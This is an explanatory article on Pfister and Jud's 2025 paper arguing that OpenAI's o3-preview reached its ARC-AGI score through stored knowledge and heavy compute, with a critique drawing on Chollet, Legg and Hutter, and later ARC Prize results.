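# Pfister and Jud's 2025 paper "OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI"

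## The o3 result of December 2024 and three readings of it

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a paper by Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, researchers at Lab42, an AI institute in Davos, Switzerland. Its subtitle, "OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI", is also its conclusion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that handles as wide a range of tasks as a human can, though definitions differ. In December 2024 the American company OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet had published in 2019 as a measure of general intelligence. Pfister and Jud argue that o3 achieved this score with stored knowledge and a great deal of computing power. They think this method works on the puzzles because the puzzles have an unusual structure, and that it would fail on most problems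 in the physical world. They also offer their own definition of intelligence and sketch a different benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems.

### The puzzles

Chollet's 2019 set now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1, since it has successors; Pfister and Jud simply call it ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, an input and an output. A single rule, different in every task, turns each input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new input. Here is a small invented task, in which dots are black cells and letters are colours:

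```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     R . .         . B .         G . .
          R . .         . B B         G G .
          . . .         . . .         . . Y

Output    . . R         . B .           ?
          . . R         B B .
          . . .         . . .
```

A left-right mirror fits both examples. Moving coloured cells two columns to the right fits the first example, but in the second it would push the blue cells off the grid. Mirroring the test input puts green in the top right corner, green in the middle and right-hand cells of the second row, and yellow in the bottom left corner. The answer is correct only if all nine cells match.

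Real tasks use up to ten colours on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Their rules rest on what Chollet calls core knowledge, basic human notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. A New York University team gave forty of the training tasks to online workers, and on average about 84% of them got each task right. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes the study in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* and adds that the figure probably overstates how people would do on the harder test sets.

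In the invented task, the solver could rule out the wrong guess without penalty by checking it against the second example before submitting anything. Pfister and Jud base much of their argument on this check.

### The record before o3

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public. The other 200 make up two private test sets, one of which has served as the hidden test in competitions since 2020. Commercial models run on their makers' computers, so a tester has to send the tasks over the internet and cannot guarantee that they stay secret. In 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the benchmark, added a semi-private test set of 100 new tasks for these models.

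The semi-private set is supposed to be as difficult as the private one, but it seems to match only roughly. When ARC Prize reran the 2020 winner for its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the program solved 17% of the semi-private tasks, compared with its winning score of 21% on the private set. Small gaps between scores on the two sets therefore mean little, but o3 opened a larger one.

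That 2020 contest drew 913 teams to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The winner used brute-force program search, in which a person writes a library of simple grid operations and the computer tries combinations of them until one reproduces the example pairs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later benchmark in the series, this remained the dominant approach for the next three years. Lab42 ran the next two contests, called ARCathons, which drew 118 and more than 265 teams. By ARC Prize's account, two teams shared first place in 2023 with 30%. In ARC Prize 2024, which offered over $1 million, the winning team reached 53.5%. A rival scored 55.5% but was ineligible because it would not publish its code. The improvement came from test-time training, in which a neural network gets brief extra training on each task's own examples before it answers.

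The organisers themselves had doubts about what these numbers measured. When ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners, it admitted that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private set, all by some variant of brute-force search. It concluded that a large fraction of the tasks carried little useful signal about general intelligence. The complaint that one can beat ARC-AGI-1 by trying things out therefore predates Pfister and Jud, although they took it a good deal further.

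### Critics from inside

Lab42 opened in July 2022 under the Mindfire Foundation, and Mindfire's *AI for science* places Chollet's definition of intelligence "at the core" of Lab42's competitions. Pfister, who also works at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, was Lab42's research director. He was still promoting the puzzles in Academia Raetica's *How do we teach AI to think?* (2024), an article for two Swiss newspapers, where he said that if a machine could solve them, "we will have taken another step towards human-level AI." For a later test he suggested everyday jobs such as brewing coffee. The 2025 paper uses coffee as an example of a problem that nobody can solve by trial and error, because pressing the wrong buttons spoils the drink.

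Pfister and Jud also helped with the handover to ARC Prize, which thanked them by name, along with their colleague Oliver Schmid. The 2024 contest's Kaggle page lists Jud as an author. By the time they wrote their criticism, they had spent years recruiting contestants for the benchmark and had watched closely how contestants raised their scores. They describe teams that trained on large numbers of artificial ARC tasks, and others that ran their programs against the hidden test set several hundred times and adjusted them to fit. Lab42 itself had raised the record past 30% after its first ARCathon by combining existing solutions, according to Academia Raetica's *Lab42* (2023).

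### What o3 scored

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. These models used to do badly on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 5% on the semi-private set.

A reasoning model is a large language model trained further to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In *o3, Oh My*, a roundup of first reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Nat McAleese, who described o1, the predecessor of o3, as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. McAleese attributed o3's gains to more of the same training. An early version of o1 had scored 18%.

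A model of this sort chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same puzzle can give different answers. Each independent run is called a sample. A tester with enough money can take many samples of one task and submit the most common answer.

ARC Prize tested a pre-release version of o3, now known as o3-preview, and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On the semi-private set, o3-preview scored 75.7% with a modest computing budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI said that it had included three quarters of the public training tasks in the model's training data. The instructions, however, were essentially just a request to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid.

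Pfister and Jud wrote about o3-preview, months before OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The released o3 was a different model, so people who argue over whether "o3" is AGI do not always mean the same system. At its medium setting, the released model scored 53% on the same semi-private tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version.

### AGI, a breakthrough, or neither

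Some observers called o3 AGI almost immediately. Mowshowitz reports that Yana Welinder did so because of the ARC result and later weakened the claim to "partial AGI". Evan Mays, who worked on OpenAI's preparedness team, also called o3 AGI, then deleted the claim. Mowshowitz disagreed with both. He thought o3 might be at AGI level in coding, but that it would have to be as good at most other tasks to count as AGI.

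The economist Tyler Cowen made a bolder claim, for different reasons. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote of the released model in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He invited readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah". After a few days of argument, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025) gave examples of such questions, such as why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, or why the painter David Burliuk's early works cost more than his late ones. He thought even human experts have a hard time answering those as well as o3 did. He granted that quite simple questions could trick the model, and he did not mind if others did not call it AGI.

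Ethan Mollick, another close observer of these models, was more hesitant. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he said he did not know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but thought one could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI", superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called Cowen's argument "half-assed". The argument rests on Cowen's own impression, and someone who expected more of AGI could ask the same questions and reach the opposite conclusion. But Pfister and Jud's analysis of the puzzles neither supports nor refutes it, because Cowen was judging a different model and gave no weight to its ARC score. To answer him, they would need their definition of intelligence, which excludes whatever a system achieves by using knowledge it already has. Answering questions about the Burliuk market seems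 a fair example of that.

On the day of the announcement, Chollet was in effect asked whether o3 was AGI. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, called his answer an "unequivocal no", though Chollet also described the model as a big milestone on the way. The post on ARC Prize's site sets out both parts of this view. Four years of ever larger language models had raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from 0% to 5%, and nobody could have got o3's result by giving an older model such as GPT-4 more computing power. He thinks the older models apply memorised procedures, which doesn't help with a task unlike anything in their training. He believes that o3 can recombine what it knows into a new procedure while it works on the task, which is why he called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to novelty.

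Chollet has separate reasons for not calling o3-preview AGI. Even at the larger budget, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find straightforward. Early trials also suggested that it would do badly on the next version of the benchmark, which a smart person could still solve without training. Chollet proposes that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. o3-preview clearly fell short of that standard. The standard is oddly demanding, since a machine could outdo people at nearly everything and still fail because of a few peculiar weaknesses. This is roughly the kind of machine that Cowen and Mollick describe.

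Noam Brown of OpenAI also thought people were reading too much into the score. He pointed out that Chollet had always denied that beating the benchmark would amount to AGI. Many others agreed with Pfister and Jud that o3-preview was not AGI, so their title is the least contentious part of the paper.

Pfister and Jud differ from the others on the breakthrough, holding that o3's performance is "not due to intelligence but due to the application of knowledge and computing resources". They argue that every puzzle rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as mirroring or recolouring, and that the example pairs let a solver check any candidate rule before committing to an answer. A system can therefore generate candidates in bulk, many of them poor, until one fits. They call this massive trialling and believe that o3 does it, relying on Chollet's description of the model, which he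 offered as speculation. Someone driving a car or facing an unfamiliar coffee machine gets only one or a few attempts, so success at the puzzles would be little evidence of success at such tasks.

The verdict is harsher than some of the text around it. A few sentences earlier, Pfister and Jud grant that systems built on language models "appear to have some capacity for abstraction and reasoning", but object that this capacity is unreliable. A system with an unreliable capacity to reason might well have used it on some of the puzzles, and they do not show that o3-preview didn't. They show that a high score is possible without much intelligence. Whether o3-preview got its score that way depends on what it did when given the tasks.

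Few published papers cite or answer Pfister and Jud, so the clearest available contrast is with Chollet, whose account of o3 they borrow. Chollet thinks o3 searches through possible lines of reasoning, and he counts a successful search as adaptation to a new task. Pfister and Jud agree that o3 searches this way, but they consider the search a substitute for intelligence that works only where many wrong attempts are tolerable.

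## How the paper defines intelligence

Whether o3's search counts as intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined, and there is no agreed definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) listed about seventy in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, and the choice among them can decide the verdict. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the performance-based family supported the claim, while definitions based on how efficiently a system acquires skills were among those that did not. The scoring is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with the dispute over Tyler Cowen's claim.

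Pfister and Jud begin by noting that AI researchers repeatedly proposed tasks they thought required intelligence, such as chess, Go or translation. When programs mastered these tasks, critics still refused to call the programs intelligent. They objected that a program had only tried a great many possibilities, that the intelligence was the programmer's, or that a small change to the task broke the program.

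In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes two competing meanings of intelligence: a collection of skills at particular tasks, and the ability to acquire new skills. Under the second, a finished chess program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. Pfister and Jud adopt this meaning and add their own argument.

### Skills and new skills

Pfister and Jud define intelligence as the ability to create skills that achieve goals under previously unknown conditions. A skill, in their terms, is the ability to achieve a specific goal under specific known conditions. Everyday life keeps producing conditions that nobody, including programmers, foresaw, so nobody can equip a machine in advance with a skill for each of them. To cope with everyday life, a machine must therefore be able to create new skills.

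The first step is the weak point, because skills often work in situations beyond those they were learned in. Someone who has only driven in Zurich will probably manage in Milan. Chollet allows for this, since what he calls a skill program can include some ability to adapt to new situations within its task. Pfister and Jud could say that the driver used a little intelligence in Milan, but then it becomes hard to distinguish using a skill from making one.

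Pfister and Jud also treat intelligence as a matter of degree. An agent is any system that acts towards goals. It is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves them, the more varied the goals and the worlds in which it pursues them, and the less knowledge it has. A world is any system with changing conditions in which someone can give an agent a goal, such as the physical universe or the game of Go. Knowledge is all the information the agent has, true or false, including its skills. Counting knowledge against the agent prevents stored skills from being mistaken for intelligence.

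A player could win or draw every game of noughts and crosses by using a table that lists the best move in each position, without understanding the game at all. A bright newcomer could find the same moves by thinking. Pfister and Jud conclude that skills and intelligence can substitute for each other when all conditions are known. They consider intelligence necessary only where conditions are unknown, or where nobody can supply the skills for another reason, such as there being too many known conditions to cover. You therefore can't tell from a perfect record at noughts and crosses how the player achieved it, and the same caution applies to test scores. Chollet makes the same point with a program that looks up the most similar situation in its memory. Given unlimited training data, it could master any video game while hardly generalising at all.

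### The No Free Lunch theorems

The No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out a general ability of this kind. They show that no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a simple version for prediction and illustrate it with the colour of the sky.

Suppose the sky is either blue (B) or green (G) each day, and a forecaster watches it for two days and predicts the third. There are eight possible three-day histories. The rule "same as yesterday" is right in four of them (BBB, GBB, BGG and GGG), and "opposite of yesterday" is right in the other four. Any other rule is also right in four, because each two-day past has two possible continuations and the forecaster can name only one. If all eight histories are equally likely, watching the sky doesn't improve the forecast.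 By the same reasoning, even after a thousand years of blue skies, green would be as likely as blue tomorrow.

Pfister and Jud cite a version about optimisation, the search for the best option among many. They recognise that it poses a difficulty, because they want intelligence to mean doing better than average on unknown problems, and the theorems appear to imply that nothing can. They answer that intelligence only has to work in worlds with regularities. In a completely random world there would be nothing to learn, and no skill could guide anyone's actions. An algorithm can therefore outperform others in regular worlds and do worse in irregular ones. If the two unchanging histories in the sky example each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six each have 1/12, "same as yesterday" is right two times in three and "opposite of yesterday" one time in three.

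This is a respectable answer, and others share it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise makes the theorems' practical relevance depend on which problems the real world contains and how well a learner's built-in preferences match them. But regularity alone isn't enough. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. Both rules are regular, so a learner needs a further preference, in this case for simple rules. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm will beat guessing if simple problems are likelier than complicated ones, although they call this result "extremely weak". They also note that under some uneven distributions of problems, all algorithms still perform equally well.

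Pfister and Jud recognise that a learner has to assume something, and they describe the choice of assumptions as a dilemma. Each further assumption narrows the set of problems and makes the algorithm more efficient on those that remain, but it also raises the chance that the algorithm will meet a world where the assumption is false. A forecaster who assumes that skies are blue needs no observations on Earth but is wrong on a planet with a green sky. One who assumes only that a sky's colour stays the same needs one observation on either planet, but would still fail where the colour changes daily.

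### Two earlier measures

Pfister and Jud reject the lesson that Chollet draws from the same theorems. Chollet argues that because no algorithm is good at everything, a measure of intelligence has to name a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we can sensibly assess at present. He thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

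Within the chosen range, he measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. Each task contributes, roughly, the expected value of this fraction:

```
skill × generalisation difficulty
---------------------------------
       priors + experience
```

Priors are the share of the solution the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest program that scored perfectly in training. If that program already works on the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score. Chollet weights each task by how much one values success at it and takes the average. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but priors and experience add up to 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the first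 scores four times as high.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the compilers of the seventy definitions, boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version, in *Universal Intelligence*, is a sum:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)      for every environment μ in E
```

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

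IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess carries little weight because it is complex. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would rank above it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out a drawback of weighting simple environments so heavily. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. The score also depends on which basic computer one uses to measure program length. No procedure can calculate K exactly, and Chollet's measure has the same problem because it also relies on shortest programs.

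Pfister and Jud agree with Chollet that a measure of intelligence should count prior knowledge against an agent. Legg and Hutter's formula does not, so a machine that started with a ready-made strategy for every simple environment would score at least as well as one that had to work the strategies out. On scope, Pfister and Jud agree with Legg and Hutter, arguing against Chollet that a tester can set any goal in any world, provided the degree of success is measurable. They worry that measuring AI against humans would tempt developers to build in human skills and errors. One of their examples is classical physics, which works only for a limited range of phenomena and contradicts quantum physics. They also want AGI to help where human skills may be of little use, such as in the world of bacteria or deep space.

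Pfister and Jud's contribution is mainly to combine these elements, none of which is new. Pei Wang's definition in Legg and Hutter's collection already includes adapting "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates an older measure that treats goals and environments separately and divides success by computational effort.

Pfister and Jud also count all of an agent's knowledge against its intelligence, whereas Chollet counts only information relevant to the task, so other knowledge barely lowers a system's score. Taken literally, their definition implies that reading a novel before solving an unfamiliar puzzle makes a person less intelligent. They presumably don't intend that, but the difference matters for a language model, which has absorbed a vast amount of text irrelevant to ARC-AGI's coloured grids.

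### Two agents without a ranking

Unlike Chollet, Legg and Hutter, Pfister and Jud give no formula for intelligence. They also leave open how to quantify efficiency or diversity and how to weigh one factor against another. This matters when comparing, for example, two agents that face the same 100 varied goals and work equally fast. The Scholar knows a great deal and achieves most of the goals, while the Castaway knows very little and achieves a few. The units of knowledge are arbitrary.

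| | Goals achieved | Knowledge | Goals ÷ knowledge | Goals ÷ square root of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 90 | 100 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Castaway | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |

The Castaway is more intelligent than the Scholar if success is divided by knowledge, but less intelligent if it is divided by the square root of knowledge. Both calculations fit the definition, since scores rise with success and fall with knowledge, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It ranks two agents only when one is at least as good as the other on every criterion. It doesn't even clearly rank o3-preview above GPT-4o, which solved far fewer of the puzzles but used far less computing power.

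Pfister and Jud reply that the rest of their paper doesn't need a quantitative version of their definition, and they leave finding the best one to further research. They note that Chollet also accepts that there may be many valid ways to measure intelligence. They seem right that most of the paper doesn't need a quantitative version, because arguing that a puzzle can be solved with stored skills instead of intelligence requires only a distinction between the two.

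The verdict that o3's performance was "not due to intelligence" is harder to reconcile with the definition. Pfister and Jud say that intelligence is a matter of degree, and a scale without numbers has no cut-off below which intelligence stops counting. The best defence is probably that the verdict concerns the cause of the score, not how much intelligence o3 has. A strong man who lifts a car with a jack hasn't demonstrated his strength. A claim about cause can be categorical without numerical weights, but it needs evidence about how o3 worked and a firm line between applying skills and creating them.

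The line between skill and intelligence is not firm. Every ARC puzzle has a rule that the solver hasn't seen, and a solver that finds the rule by any method can then do something it couldn't do before. By Pfister and Jud's own wording, this looks like creating a skill, though perhaps inefficiently. Chollet calls a program that studies an ARC task and writes a solution an "intelligent system", and reserves "skill" for the solution. Pfister and Jud could answer that the conditions were known all along, because each rule combines familiar operations. But most new problems combine familiar things, and the definition doesn't specify how unusual a combination must be to count as unknown. *Universal Intelligence* made a milder version of their complaint in 2007, saying that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work without "much intelligence", which still allows for some.

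### Pfister's longer paper

Two months later, Pfister's *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence* (2025) developed the definition into a theory of how intelligence might work. Pfister argues that an agent in unknown conditions has to predict how an action will affect its goal without performing the action. To do this, it needs a model of the world, which it extends by reasoning. He names three main methods of reasoning: deduction, which draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are; induction, which generalises from cases; and abduction, which infers a possible explanation, as when someone sees apples fall and arrives at the idea of gravity. He considers abduction the most powerful because it can introduce new concepts.

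These methods are also Pfister's response to the dilemma about assumptions. Induction, for example, succeeds only in a world where generalising works, so using it already involves an assumption. He would give AGI as few and as basic assumptions as possible, and suggests that building several AGIs with different sets of assumptions may help. He is wary even of preferring simple explanations, since a given world may not be simple, but without that preference it is hard to see how a learner could choose between 10 and 58.

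Pfister thinks none of this requires consciousness. The water flea Daphnia swims towards green light, which indicates food, and away from ultraviolet light, which harms it. He says that green light has a meaning for the flea because the flea uses it successfully. This is a skill, and on his account intelligence is whatever produces such skills. He describes it as an optimisation algorithm and gives reinforcement learning as an example. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that o3 relies on trial and error, because reinforcement learning also proceeds largely by trial and error. If reinforcement learning can be an example of intelligence, then trial and error can't be disqualifying in itself, and the objection has to be about how many trials a system needs and what they cost.

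Pfister's judgement of large language models and similar systems is correspondingly milder. He writes that they seem able to reason and to solve unfamiliar problems to a limited extent, and that they rest "primarily, but not exclusively" on skills. A graded definition of intelligence can support this judgement much better than it can support the categorical one about o3.

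## Did o3 score by trying many solutions?

Pfister and Jud's argument about o3 goes roughly as follows:

1. Every ARC-AGI-1 rule combines operations from a small, finite set.
2. A solver can check a candidate rule on the example pairs before submitting an answer.
3. Search can therefore replace insight, because a solver can try combinations until one fits.
4. o3 searched in this way, at great cost.
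5. Its score therefore shows knowledge and computing power, not intelligence.

The first three steps are about the puzzles, and one can accept them without knowing anything about o3.

### What makes the puzzles searchable

Pfister and Jud cite arc-dsl as an example of such a set of operations. It is a small programming language that Michael Hodel wrote for the puzzles, with commands such as mirroring a grid or picking out the largest object. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a similar toolkit in *ConceptARC at Scale* that can express every task in ConceptARC, an easier collection of puzzles in the same format. The combinations also tend to be short. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and put the average ARC-AGI-1 rule at 1.3 steps. A set of 100 operations allows 10,000 ordered pairs and a million triples. A computer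 can try all of these quickly, but the ten billion chains of five would take longer.

Both toolkits were made after the tasks, however, and a hidden task may need an operation that nobody has listed. Pfister and Jud partly concede this in a footnote. They note that Chollet's list of core knowledge omits logical operations such as AND and NOT, which several tasks use. They also find it unclear whether derived concepts count, such as multiplication, which can be derived from addition, followed by division and eventually prime numbers. If they do count, the set stays small only if someone limits how many to include.

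Pfister and Jud also distinguish exploration, by which they mean finding a useful way to frame a problem, from exploitation, which is finding the best solution within that frame. Deciding to treat a journey as a matter of minimising cost is exploration, and comparing fares and travel times is exploitation. (Elsewhere in AI, the same words usually mean trying untested options and sticking with options known to work.)

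Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses a puzzle to show how much framing can matter. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chequerboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying arrangements could take a very long time. But every domino covers one black and one red square, and the missing corners have the same colour, so it can't be done.

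Pfister and Jud think ARC-AGI-1 never requires this kind of insight, because every task is framed the same way, as finding the simplest combination of known operations that turns the inputs into the outputs. That seems a little hasty. A solver often has to do some framing on a small scale, by deciding which cells form an object and which are background, and Vahdati and colleagues note that several divisions may be plausible.

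Checking a rule against the example pairs is also a weaker test than Pfister and Jud suggest. They write that a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces every example output. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a ConceptARC task where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. A searcher therefore needs some sense of which rules are natural, just as it would to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 rather than 58.

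Even so, Pfister and Jud seem right that a high score doesn't require much insight. ARC Prize reported in 2024 that a large ensemble of low-compute competition programs could solve 81% of the private tasks. But the search needs some guidance. Vahdati and colleagues found that unguided search rarely gets past 30%, while systems that have learned what to try first reach 72% to 80%.

None of this shows that o3 itself tried many solutions. Roitblat warned people who see general intelligence in benchmark scores against inferring a system's method from its success, and the warning also applies to Pfister and Jud.

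### How o3 used its attempts

In the ARC Prize post that Pfister and Jud rely on, Chollet suggested that o3's search through chains of thought was perhaps a little like that of AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches many lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones. A second model would presumably evaluate how promising each chain was. Pfister and Jud quote his remark that the search "has to explore an enormous number of paths through program space", but leave out his warning shortly before it that "we can only speculate" about the details.

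They also leave out two parts of the post that count against them. Chollet wrote that the results weren't just a matter of brute-force computing. He also wrote that o3's candidate rules are instructions in ordinary language, which can't be run on a grid like a computer program. The winner of the 2020 competition could run each candidate and see whether the output matched. To test a rule in words, a model has to work through it in words and may make a mistake. On Chollet's account, then, o3 couldn't reliably check its candidates, even though the puzzles allow a reliable check.

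Others doubted that o3 did any such search. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that o3 was a single language model, which OpenAI had trained with more reinforcement learning and then sampled many times. He saw no evidence of a tree search beyond hearsay, and admitted that he had made the mistake of believing o1 used one. Melanie Mitchell, writing the day after the announcement in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, wasn't sure who was right. She had first called the method brute force, but decided that "heuristic search" was closer, because a trained network generates the lines of reasoning instead of running through all of them.

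ARC Prize's figures fit Lambert's account well. The table shows how many tokens (words and word fragments) o3-preview generated per attempt.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total tokens | Tokens per attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | about 56,000 | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | about 46,000 | 82.8% |
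| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 | 91.5% |

On the semi-private tasks, attempts were equally long in both runs, but the expensive run had about 171 times as many, which accounts for nearly all of the 172-fold difference in compute. The public tasks fit this pattern less well because attempts in the expensive run were only half as long, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. But the cost listed for the public tasks is also odd, since 111 million tokens at ARC Prize's rate of $80 per million would cost about $9,000, not $66,772.

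o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per task. About a thousand more attempts per task added about 12 points, so trying that many solutions can't account for most of the score.

How OpenAI combined the attempts also matters. Lambert and Mitchell both understood that it submitted the most common answer, which is different from trying candidates until one fits. Suppose the right answer turns up in 1% of attempts and a particular wrong answer in 5%. A solver that can check its candidates needs only one right answer, and the chance of getting at least one in 1,024 attempts is over 99.99%. A solver that submits the most common answer will almost certainly be wrong, and more attempts make that more likely. Taking the most common answer makes a model more reliable only when it already gives the right answer more often than any other.

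o3 may still have used trial and error within a single attempt. 56,000 tokens is about the length of a short novel, long enough to propose a rule, work through the examples, find a mismatch and start again. Other reasoning models do this. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes a chain of thought from QwQ 32B, an open model, that suggests each input row appears three times in the output, then breaks off at the third row with a "Wait".

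However, this kind of trial and error is fairly small in scale. If proposing and checking one rule takes 500 tokens, an attempt can cover about 110 candidates, whereas a conventional program search can test millions. A long chain of thought also doesn't prove that a task needed much searching. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 task on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

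Pfister and Jud contrast intelligence with "guided guessing". But a person also makes guided guesses when they check a hunch about a puzzle against the examples and drop it when it fails. Any difference probably lies in how good the guidance is and where it came from. A model that has seen hundreds of similar puzzles needs less intelligence to guess well.

### What o3 already knew

Pfister and Jud complain about competitors who trained on artificial tasks, but they leave out better evidence on this point. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, and Mitchell wondered whether such a version would do as well.

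Results from the released o3 partly answer this question. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, although some of the public tasks were probably in its training data. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low setting. It scored 53% at medium, where seven tasks it did not answer were marked wrong. At the high setting, it answered only 37 tasks, too few for a meaningful score.

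The training may explain only part of the drop from 75.7% to 53%, because OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat, and it had less computing power available for each task. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed. Even so, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score. ARC Prize found even this hard to explain, because models that write a single chain of thought usually stayed near 30%. It speculated that o3 might use a more advanced form of sampling, so Lambert's account isn't settled either.

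Beger and colleagues tested the released o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which are built around 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and had to state its rule in words along with the answer grid. The team then sorted the rules by hand. Some captured the intended idea, some fitted the examples in an unintended way, and some didn't fit the examples at all.

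o3 got 77% of the puzzles right with the grids given as text and a medium reasoning setting, compared with 73% for people recruited online. When it could also run Python code, it got 76% right. About 27% of those correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of the people's correct answers. The human figure is less certain because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the people's rules. Classifying the rules also took judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. A model's stated rule may not be how it found its answer, but the rule and grid matched in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

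o3 clearly took shortcuts more often than people did. Still, it stated the intended rule for nearly three quarters of its correct answers, which is a lot for a system that supposedly succeeds by churning out poor candidates. Besides, a shortcut that works isn't a failure of intelligence as Pfister and Jud define it, since they don't require a solver to use human concepts. The shortcuts that should trouble them are those that fail on a new grid, like Gemini's.

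A smaller experiment by Beger and colleagues tested the role of knowledge more directly. Testers normally give a model each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour. The team replaced the digits with symbols such as ? and &, which doesn't change the intended rules. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, the score of OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Unless the symbols are awkward for the model in some other way, familiarity with the usual format seems to account for only about 14 points of the score.

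By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues, the people behind the benchmark, had moved closer to Pfister and Jud. They concluded that the performance of reasoning models is tied to what the models know. Much as Pfister and Jud say about the puzzles, they think AI can reliably take over a kind of task if the training data cover it well enough and the answers can be verified. As evidence they cite a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the usual ARC colours for those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

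They suspect that models can now overfit even to hidden tasks, because these resemble the public ones, but they can't tell how much this raises the scores. They still credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Pfister and Jud rule out any such ability in their verdict on o3.

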